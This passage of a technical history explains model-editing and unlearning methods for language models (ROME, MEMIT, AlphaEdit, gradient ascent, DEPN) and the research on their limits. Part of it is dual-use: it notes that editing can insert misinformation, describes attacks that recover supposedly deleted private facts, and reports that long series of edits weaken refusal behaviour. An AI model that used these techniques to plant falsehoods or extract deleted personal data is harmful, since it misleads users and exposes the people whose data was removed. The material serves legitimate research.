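Kevin Meng, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, three of the paper's four authors, were supported by an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on risks from advanced AI. So AI safety money was going into fact editing two years before safety researchers began to work on unlearning hazardous knowledge. But the grant doesn't show that the later work took its methods from ROME. The paper says its work could make models more transparent and let people correct errors with fewer resources, but warns that people could also use it to insert misinformation.

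### Thousands of edits at once

Simply repeating ROME doesn't scale to many edits. On GPT-J, it worked well for up to ten edits and deteriorated from 32 on. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on each of the three CounterFact tests. This is about chance level, since each test checks which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability.

These results come from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT. Unlike ROME, MEMIT fits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Open Philanthropy also funded this project.

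To fit many facts together, MEMIT gives up ROME's demand that the layer store each new pair exactly. It minimizes the error on the old pairs plus the error on the new ones, which gives the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R holds the difference between the wanted and current output for each key. C₀ is the same kind of statistic as C in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. MEMIT's edit is less exact but disturbs the old outputs less. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ = diag(1, 4), the first number in the output would move from 1 to about 2.1 instead of to 3, and the two old outputs would shift by about 0.9 and 0.2 instead of 1.6 and 0.4.

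Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J to choose which layers to edit, and selected the whole range in which the MLP layers mattered, layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The six layers together have to supply the difference between this target and the current state. MEMIT edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference, then runs the model again because the edit affects the later layers. It then edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. Each layer contributes about the same amount, and no matrix has to change very much.

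After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, against 67.6 for fine-tuning and 50.3 for repeated ROME. Fine-tuning also ruined the model's fluency. With only a few edits, ROME still did better on paraphrased prompts. Some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were hard for every method to edit.

### Keeping edits away from other knowledge

MEMIT trades off adding new knowledge against preserving old knowledge, and each edit in a long series degrades the old knowledge a little. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use.

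Suppose a layer has three neurons, and every key worth preserving has a zero in third place, such as (1, 4, 0). Changing the third column of W then leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, because each key's zero multiplies that column. A new key such as (1, 1, 1) has a nonzero third entry, so the editor can store the new fact entirely in the third column. The directions in which every preserved key has a zero component form a null space.

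In a real model, Fang and colleagues collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the keys use that direction. From the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of nearly zero (below 0.01), they build a projection matrix P. Multiplying any proposed change Δ by P removes the part that would affect the preserved keys, so that

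(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The model's output for the sampled facts therefore stays the same, however large the change. The update formula is very close to MEMIT's, with P serving the same purpose as C₀ and a further term that preserves facts edited in earlier rounds. The developer needs to compute P only once.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Meta's LLaMA3-8B, in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 94.2% when the prompt was paraphrased, compared with about 65% on both tests for MEMIT. AlphaEdit preserved performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while with MEMIT and other earlier methods performance fell close to zero by about 2,000 edits.

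The share of neighboring facts that stayed intact still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, and only to the extent that directions with small eigenvalues are unused. A landmark close to the edited one has its own key, which may well extend into the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free.

### What accumulates over thousands of edits

In early 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found that scores on neighboring facts fell steadily as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated, until a single "disabling edit" crippled the model. The earlier edits had presumably left the model fragile, because the same edit did no such harm when the researchers made it first.

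Storage capacity is not the limit either. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B. The model kept the new facts and its general language ability when it received all the edits in one batch, but when it received them one at a time, with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it failed after about 2,000.

The paper attributes the difference to how far the weights can drift. When applied repeatedly, MEMIT computes each change without regard to earlier edits, and in the worst case the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit accounts for earlier keys, which slows the worst-case growth to the logarithm of that number, but it never revises earlier changes. A batch solution fits all the facts jointly, and its total change stays below a fixed limit.

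Liu and colleagues showed that a developer can get the batch solution even when facts arrive one at a time. The batch update for all the facts so far is BA⁻¹. A is the old-knowledge statistic plus kkᵀ for every new key, and B is the sum of rkᵀ over the new facts, where r is each fact's gap measured on the original weights. Each new fact adds one term to A and one to B, so the developer can recompute the update without keeping a list of past facts. The result matches the batch solution exactly for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets, but not for methods like MEMIT, in which each layer's target depends on the edits to lower layers.

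With this method, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still gave the new answer in 91.3% of cases after 10,000 single edits. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. Although the weights stayed stable, the older problem of generalization remained, and the edits held for only 49.0% of paraphrases. This test was stricter than CounterFact's usual one because the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

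Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiment and confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, which is chance level. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. This is a concern for anyone editing a model for safety, because a long series of unrelated factual corrections could weaken its refusals.

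Suresh and Hariharan also reported results they couldn't explain. GPT-J recovered almost completely between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, which may be an artifact of the evaluation. The edited models wrote incoherent text even where their scores were good, and the cause could be the editing or a fault in the released code. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the hidden state, a step the formula doesn't account for.

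The best results at very large scale come from editors that adjust each change based on all the previous ones. For every new fact, they calculate the direction in which a layer's output should move, subtract the average direction over all edits so far, and divide by the typical spread. Ma, Chen and colleagues argue in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) that this keeps the changes small and nearly independent, because a push common to all the edits would otherwise add up. The averages become more accurate with every edit, so early edits help later ones.

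After about 20,000 edits, MEMIT scored close to zero in nearly all of Ma and colleagues' tests. AlphaEdit's results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. On Llama-3-8B, it gave the new answer in 86% of cases on one dataset and 6% on another, and on Mistral-7B it scored zero throughout. StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues developed, reached 91% and 98% on the same two datasets with Llama-3-8B. It still scored 72% after 500,000 edits on a third dataset, and the longest runs went to two million edits. Removing the normalization from StableEdit lowered Mistral's success rate from 78.9% to 39.1%, its score before any editing.

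Researchers dispute how much these percentages mean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, criticize the usual tests of whether other facts survive an edit. For those facts, CounterFact checks only that the model still rates the old answer as more likely than the new one. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model that places another Seattle landmark in Portland can still pass if it rates Seattle above Paris. On ZsRE, another common dataset, the unedited Llama 3 model agreed with the reference answer on only about a third of the questions meant to test whether its knowledge survived. The paper recommends comparing the model's full range of predictions before and after the edit.

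*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the success scores. It edits a statement into a model and then queries the model with the negated form. A model that has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris should not complete "The Space Needle is not in the city of" with "Paris". The paper concludes that most of the measured gains are illusory, because the edit ties the subject to the new answer regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

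Editing also has a strong competitor that leaves the weights unchanged. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods that change or add parameters with SCR, a simple system that keeps new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. SCR did better than all nine when the models answered freely and another model judged their answers. On a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, SCR averaged 60.2 over four tests after a series of edits, compared with 24.2 for AlphaEdit. The edited model often began with the new answer but returned to the old one as it reasoned. AlphaEdit did preserve the model's mathematical ability through 100 edits, while ROME reduced it almost to zero.

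Retrieval makes each answer slower, but it looks like the better choice in most cases for keeping a model up to date. It doesn't work for deletion, because the old fact remains in the weights and anyone who runs the model without the added text will still get it.

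## 2015 to 2023: Unlearning for privacy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets people require an organization to correct personal data about them and, in some cases, to erase it "without undue delay". Article 17 lists the grounds for erasure, such as the person having withdrawn consent or the organization having had no lawful basis for using the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some scientific research.

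The article doesn't mention trained models. A company can delete a row from a database, but a model that learned from the row may still reproduce it. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. If a company developed a model unlawfully, the authorities may order it to erase the dataset or even retrain the model, as the law firm CMS notes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. Complying without retraining is still difficult. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report the EDPB commissioned, describes techniques for erasing data from AI models as early-stage research.

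### Forgetting one training example

The idea of machine unlearning is slightly older than the GDPR. Cao and Yang (2015), at Columbia University, introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One of their reasons was privacy, and they cited a ruling by the EU's highest court on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Another was security, because an attacker might slip bad examples into the training data of a malware detector, which would then have to forget them. Forgetting could also make a product less annoying. After a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", he kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search.

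Their method works for learning algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages, of which 200 contain the word "prize". It estimates that 200/1,000, or 20%, of spam contains the word. To forget one of those 200 messages, the system subtracts one from each count and gets 199/999, the same estimate it would have reached without that message. For one malware detector, this kind of update took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

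Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Removing an example therefore changes the first step that used it and every later step. Cao and Yang suggested resuming training from the finished model with the example left out. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that with as many steps as a deep network needs, the result can end up arbitrarily far from what retraining would have produced.

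Both groups compared an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. Cao and Yang counted how often the two gave the same prediction on a set of test inputs. Bourtoule and colleagues set a stricter standard. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset plus one person's records. A method achieves unlearning if

distribution of models from training on D′ and then unlearning the records = distribution of models from training on D

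The definition compares distributions because training is random. The initial weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A given set of weights could have come from training with or without the deleted examples, so proof of deletion has to come from the procedure that produced the weights rather than from inspecting them.

This standard is also stricter than differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can influence a model. That limit is never zero, because a model that no record could influence would learn nothing. The strict definition of unlearning requires the deleted record to have no influence at all.

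### Splitting the data to make retraining cheaper

The obvious way to meet the standard is to retrain from scratch after every deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models never exchange information, and they vote on each answer. A person's record influences only the model trained on its shard, so the developer has to retrain only that model to delete the record.

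Slicing reduces retraining time further. The developer adds each shard's data to the training in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage. After a request, retraining resumes from the last copy trained without the record. With S shards and R slices per shard, retraining for one request is at best (R + 1)S/2 times faster than full retraining, when the record is in the last slice. If the record is equally likely to be in any slice, slicing saves about a third of the retraining time on average.

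The speedup shrinks sharply when several deletion requests are handled at once. With 20 shards and 50 slices, handling one request can be at most 510 times faster than full retraining. In a test on purchase records, handling eight requests was only 4.63 times faster, because eight records scattered at random fall in about seven of the 20 shards. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category, and voting didn't make up for it.

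Bourtoule and colleagues did not test language models, but the drawbacks are easy to foresee. A language model gets much of its ability from the breadth of its training text, so a model trained on a twentieth of that text would be much weaker. Every answer would also require running 20 models. Retraining even one shard of a corpus with trillions of words takes a lot of computation, and removing a person's address may mean retraining several. On ImageNet, starting from models already trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy to about two percentage points, but a language model's personal data usually comes from that initial training. A developer also has to adopt the scheme before training begins, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

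### Training in reverse

By 2022, some language models had revealed personal data. In 2021, the South Korean chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a lawsuit. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* and propose a remedy that takes much less computation than retraining. They train the model on the text to be forgotten but reverse the usual updates, so that the model becomes less likely to produce that text.

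Language models train on a loss that measures how badly they predict a text. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

L(x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, based on the tokens before it. If the model has memorized a phone number and gives each digit a probability of 99%, each digit adds only about 0.01 to the loss. At a probability of 1%, each digit adds about 4.6. Normal training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which moves them in the direction that increases it:

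new weights = old weights + η × gradient of L(x)

Here η is the step size. The gradient covers every weight in the network, and the weights that contribute most to predicting the phone number tend to change most. The method does not involve finding where the model stores the number.

Gradient ascent has no natural end point. Normal training slows down as it succeeds, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. In gradient ascent, this gradient starts out tiny for a memorized token and grows as the model forgets it. The loss has no upper limit, and nothing in the objective protects the model's other abilities, so a developer who continues for too long will wreck the model.

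Jang and colleagues therefore used two measures to decide when to stop unlearning. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions in a text at which the model's top choice is the actual next token. To calculate extraction likelihood, they cut the text at every possible point, had the model continue from each one, and measured the share of ten-token runs in its continuations that also occurred in the rest of the original. They counted a text as forgotten when both measures were no higher than their averages on 10,000 texts the model had not seen in training. For the largest model, these thresholds were 34.0% for memorization accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

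The rule roughly approximates the retraining standard, since a retrained model would not have seen the text. But it tests only the wording, so a model could pass on a paragraph containing someone's home address and still give the address when asked.

The experiments used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model trained on an 825-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. The researchers chose 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract from models trained on the Pile. The table shows averages over five random samples when each model had to forget 32 passages at once. The general tasks are nine tests of language, common sense and science, scored by accuracy. The dialogue score measures word overlap with reference replies.

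| Parameters | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | General tasks | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model forgot the passages after about 11 weight updates and kept nearly all of its abilities, but the smallest could barely hold a conversation after unlearning. Jang and colleagues estimated that unlearning in the largest model took 3.5 million times less computation than training a comparable model from scratch.

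Other results suggest that the models had learned to avoid the passages, not that they had become like models that never saw them. After unlearning, the largest model's extraction likelihood was 1.6%, well below the 5.5% for unseen text. In one example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had memorized a page of a publisher's office addresses. After unlearning, it continued the page with a garbled web address and then nonsense about "level one" and "level two". A model that had never seen the page would more likely have invented a plausible address.

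Forgetting more text at once did more damage. When the researchers made the largest model forget 128 passages at once, its average on the general tasks fell from 52.3% to between 34.8% and 50.2%, depending on the sample. In the worst case, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage dropped from 62.2% to 0.4%. Forgetting the same 128 passages in four groups of 32, one after another, caused almost no damage. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones took only one or two passes to forget. Jang and colleagues suspected this was because the passages resembled one another. If so, sequential unlearning might help less with more varied requests.

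The damage to the model's other abilities also depended on the kind of text it forgot. Forgetting eight passages of corporate email lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the general tasks by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from the background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. Text with a rigid format, such as lists of email addresses, seemed easier to remove without this damage than ordinary prose. Jang and colleagues did not explain why, but one likely reason is that ordinary prose shares more words and patterns with the other text the model has to write.

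### Privacy neurons

Gradient ascent can change every weight in a model to remove a single phone number. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead adapted the search for knowledge neurons to private text and tried to silence only the neurons responsible for it. They describe this as the first use of model editing for privacy protection, although Dai and colleagues had erased private relations such as place of birth two years earlier.

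The main change to the search was that it had to handle more than one token. Dai and colleagues had scored neurons by their effect on a single word, but a phone number or a full name consists of several tokens. Wu and colleagues scored each neuron by its effect on all of them:

score = (w/20) × the sum, over 20 steps and all tokens, of P′/P

The symbols mean the same as in the original score, except that P is now the probability of one token of the private text. Dividing by P makes the score depend on relative changes, so doubling a digit's probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling another's from 40% to 80%.

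To remove several items at once, the developer finds the neurons with the highest scores for each private text, then sets the activations of the neurons that appear most often across the texts to zero. This takes no further training.

Wu and colleagues trained BERT on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose correspondence became public during a federal investigation. They then tried to make it forget 20 phone numbers by silencing 200 of its 36,864 neurons. They measured the risk by exposure, which compares the true number's rank in the model's ordering of all possible numbers with the size of that list:

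exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true number)

Each one-point drop in exposure means that someone guessing in the model's order would need twice as many attempts. Silencing the neurons reduced average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which makes a typical number about 60 times harder to guess. The model still predicted other emails almost as well, with perplexity rising from 3.07 to 3.11. But BERT's exposure was 1.58 before it was trained on any Enron emails. Compared with that baseline, which is close to the retraining standard, the edited model still ranked a typical number about 300 times too high.

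Several of the other results count against the idea that the search had found where the numbers were stored:

- Silencing 200 neurons at random reduced exposure to 12.48, so about half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right neurons. The original search by Dai and colleagues did nearly as well as the new one, at 10.75.
- The effect depended on the wording. All the numbers in one test had followed the phrase "Contact me at" in the training emails. With that prompt, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77, but with "You can call me at" it fell only from 13.04 to 12.84. Wu and colleagues took the reduction across all six prompts as a sign of robustness, but a drop of 0.2 means only about 15% more guesses.
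- The method broke down with larger requests. For 1,000 items, silencing 2,000 neurons reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, and perplexity rose to 3.81.

The neurons did matter, since choosing them by score worked better than choosing them at random. But most of them probably helped the model finish a familiar sentence with a memorized number, and other parts of the network could still produce that number after a different opening.

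### When a deleted fact counts as deleted

ROME was a more powerful edit than silencing neurons. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J. In the main test, the edit made the model answer "dummy" instead of the true answer, and it scored 99.6% on the usual measure of editing success.

They proposed a harder test. A fact counts as deleted only if the answer is absent from a small set of candidates that an attacker can obtain from the model:

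attack success = share of facts whose true answer is among the B candidates

Patil and colleagues allow 20 candidates in their main results. They give three reasons for allowing more than one. An attacker might be able to check several guesses, as with a password. A harasser could write to several possible email addresses without knowing which is right. And people who ask a company to delete their work address are unlikely to be satisfied if the model reliably lists it among ten others.

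Many of the deletions failed this test. The researchers recovered the answer in 38% of 587 cases with access to the model's internal states, and in 29% without it. The worst result was for MEMIT on another dataset, where they recovered 89% of the facts. All the answers were single tokens, which made them easy to check.

Some of these recoveries may be informed guesses. A list of 20 candidate answers could well include the sport an athlete plays even if the model had never read about the athlete. A model retrained without someone's data could therefore fail Patil and colleagues' test by inferring the answer from other facts, even though it meets the retraining standard by definition.

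The researchers also tried an editing objective that, besides changing the final output, made the model as uncertain as possible about the answer in its intermediate layers. This cut the success rate of attackers with internal access from 38% to 2.4%, although accuracy on neighboring facts dropped by 6.3 points instead of 3.8. The success rate of attackers without internal access stayed at about 28%. None of the objectives they tried protected against every kind of attack.

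The usual editing score would have led a developer to believe that the original edits had worked. The answer no longer appeared in the model's normal output, but the model could still compute it. Editing methods were built to make a new answer more likely than the old one, which can happen without removing the old one. This also supports the doubt about whether ROME's edits show where the old fact was stored.

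### From personal records to hazardous knowledge

Patil and colleagues were also concerned with safety, writing that it seemed problematic for a model to be able to describe how to make a bioweapon and merely decline to do so. Safety researchers who took up that problem in 2024 could draw much of their framework from the earlier privacy research: the forget set and the retain set, the ideal of a model retrained without the forget set, and gradient ascent as a simple baseline. None of these requires knowing where a model stores information. The privacy methods that relied on localization, DEPN and deletion with ROME, had less encouraging results.

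The framework requires someone to specify which data to remove. A person who invokes Article 17 gives a name, and the company can search for records that contain it. But nobody can list all the texts that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The relevant knowledge is spread across textbooks, journal articles and online discussions, most of which have legitimate uses, and medical students need much of it. A model retrained without all of these texts would be ignorant of biology.

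The amount of material is also a problem. Cao and Yang pointed out that unlearning works best when the data to forget is small compared with the training set, and that retraining may be better otherwise. Jang and colleagues damaged their largest model by removing 128 short passages at once, and DEPN had almost no effect on 1,000 phone numbers. The literature of a scientific field is far larger than either of these sets. It is also mostly ordinary prose, so gradient ascent on a virology paper lowers the probability of words like "cell" and "temperature" along with anything dangerous.

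The privacy tests don't transfer well to hazardous knowledge either. Unlike with a phone number, it matters very little whether a model can recite a particular paragraph about viruses. The danger is in what the model can explain in its own words, often over many steps, and neither a measure of verbatim recall nor a list of 20 one-word answers captures that. Phone numbers are also arbitrary, so a model that has truly lost one can't work it out from other knowledge. But a model that still understands the rest of biology may be able to reconstruct much of what a developer removed, as Bogen and colleagues warned.

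## 2023: Where a fact is found does not predict where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT change the layers that causal tracing picks out, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Attempts to delete facts with these methods relied on the same assumption. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (January 2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues at Google and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tested it. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing linked the fact to a layer and how well ROME could overwrite it at that layer. They found essentially no relationship between the two.

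### How averages had hidden the mismatch

Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing, but they averaged both over many facts first. On average, the tracing effects in GPT-2 XL peaked in the middle layers, and edits to the middle layers worked best. Two averages can agree like this even if tracing is no guide to any single fact, as in this invented example:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 17 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 17 |
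|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 60% | 10% | 99% | 97% |
| Fact B | 40% | 20% | 99% | 97% |
| Fact C | 5% | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Average | 35% | 30% | 99% | 97% |

On average, the model appears to store facts mainly in layer 6, which is also the best layer to edit. Fact C traces almost entirely to layer 17, but editing layer 6 still works better for it than editing layer 17.

Real facts vary in much the same way. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, the tracing effect for many of them peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1, as Hase and colleagues do), but it can also change facts that trace to other layers.

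### 652 facts at nine layers

The researchers took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate in every case. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighboring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. They expressed it as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed:

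tracing effect = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

P is the probability of the true answer, so an effect of 0.5 means the restoration recovered half the probability that the noise had removed.

They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact, separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. GPT-J has 28 layers, and layer 6 is ROME's default. The score for each edit was the share of the possible gain in probability that it achieved for the new answer:

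rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the new answer from 2% to 98% scores about 0.98.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 had very slightly lower rewrite scores there, with a correlation of −0.13. Their scores would have been higher if facts were easiest to overwrite where the model stores them. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The minus sign at layer 6 probably means little, since the correlation there was −0.006 with the unscaled measures that Meng and colleagues had used.

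Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from all the layers and asked what best predicted the rewrite score. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Someone who knows nothing about an individual edit can do no better than guess the average score every time. R² is the proportion of the squared error in those guesses that disappears with more information:

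R² = 1 − (squared error with the information / squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 0% means the information doesn't help, and 100% means it allows perfect guesses. Knowing only which layer ROME had edited gave an R² of 94.7%, and knowing only the tracing effect gave 1.6%. Knowing both gave 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to knowing the layer.

### Five versions of the editing task

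Tracing adds noise to the subject and looks for what restores the true answer, while ROME leaves the subject unchanged and overwrites the fact so that the model gives a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, some closer to tracing, to see whether tracing results would predict where to edit. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five.

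The example prompt in the table is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The third column gives R² for ROME, first from the layer alone and then with tracing added. The last column gives the largest gain from adding tracing across the four methods, in percentage points.

| Task | Goal of the edit | R² for ROME | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 94.7% → 94.8% | 0.2 |
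| Tracing reversal | Bring out the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4% → 31.0% | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 42.2% → 42.5% | 3.2 |

Fact forcing is the closest match to tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and aims at the same answer. With fine-tuning as the editing method, it also produced the only relationship between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues counted as a success. They attributed it to the noise, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other tasks. But answering questions about a scrambled name has little practical use, and even for this task they concluded that always editing an early-to-middle MLP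 layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Fact erasure is the task closest to unlearning. The location of the old answer might not matter to an editor who is writing in a new one, but it seemingly should matter when the goal is to remove the old answer. Hase and colleagues tested this on 489 facts, leaving out those for which GPT-J gave the true answer a probability below 2%. With ROME and MEMIT, tracing did not help predict how well the erasure worked to any statistically detectable degree. With fine-tuning, it added 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

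This is strong evidence that a trace doesn't show where to suppress a fact. It is much weaker evidence about removal, because the score only measured how unlikely the true answer had become after a prompt. Later in 2023, Hase and Bansal worked with Patil on recovering facts that ROME had supposedly deleted from GPT-J. They did not check whether the recovered facts were those that traced to other layers, which would have connected the two results. (Lee and colleagues later put the question of location to unlearning directly.)

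### Was there anything for tracing to predict?

Nearly all of the sensitivity to layer choice that the 94.7% figure suggests for ROME comes from the last layer tried, layer 28. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer the researchers tried, and the prediction errors in the paper imply that it was close to zero at layer 28.

ROME makes its change at the subject's tokens, and attention in a later layer has to carry that change to the end of the prompt. No attention follows layer 28, so an edit there can hardly affect the answer. The layer predicts success so well mainly because layer 28, one of the nine sites, could never have worked.

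At the other eight sites, almost every edit succeeded. If ROME can overwrite nearly any fact at nearly any layer, success varies too little for any localization method to predict. The headline result alone is therefore compatible with tracing being perfectly accurate about where GPT-J stores each fact.

The results for paraphrases are more informative because success varied much more. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in how well ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts, and adding tracing raised this only to 30.3%. For an overall score that averaged rewriting, paraphrases and neighboring facts, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers. So the finding isn't just a result of the lack of variation in the rewrite scores.

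The result could also arise if the model stores a fact a little in every layer, since any edit would then change part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding tracing for these facts raised R² from 92.7% to 92.9%. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for questions from the ZsRE dataset, and for traces taken only at the subject's last token. It held too for a second localization method, which sets the MLP outputs over the subject to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls.

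The experiments covered only two small models and facts written as short English statements that a word or two could complete. Hase and colleagues warned that larger models and other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Both of their localization methods operated on whole layers, and researchers later replied that some other kinds of localization do help.

### Why an edit can work far from the fact

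Tracing shows where a model's hidden states carry information about the answer as it processes a prompt, but editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will alter that answer. The two locations could be the same, though the design of a transformer does not guarantee it.

ROME has an advantage here because its search for a new value automatically accounts for what the other layers contribute. If ten layers add information that favors "Seattle", ROME can look for a vector in another layer that favors "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh them. Hase and colleagues proposed that this happens and that an edit to one layer can override what 5 or 10 other layers have accumulated. They summarized their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

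Meng and colleagues had conjectured something very similar when they introduced ROME, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. On that view, the layer in which GPT-J stores a fact is an accident of training, and there is no reason to expect an edit to work best there. Hase and colleagues therefore refuted the use of a trace to choose the layer for a particular fact, but not the idea that MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues' own conjecture should already have cast doubt on using a trace this way. The edits by Hase and colleagues also worked well outside the middle of the network, at layers 1 and 25.

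The two groups disagree about how surprising this is. Meng and colleagues supported their conjecture with the finding that reordering layers barely changes a model's behavior. Hase and colleagues cited research on the same question to make nearly the opposite point, that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model because each layer depends on the output of earlier ones. Perhaps only neighboring layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues left the override hypothesis for others to test.

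Hase and colleagues also argued that tracing had some use. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But this result is also an average, and they noted that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

ROME can easily rewrite a fact by editing almost anywhere in the model. If the override hypothesis is right, this is a reason to doubt that ROME removes anything.

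### When a successful edit proves nothing about location

Researchers often argue in the other direction, from editing to location. They change a candidate site, see the behavior change as expected, and conclude that the fact is stored there. Dai and colleagues did this with knowledge neurons, and Meng and colleagues did it with ROME. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strongly a successful edit supports that conclusion.

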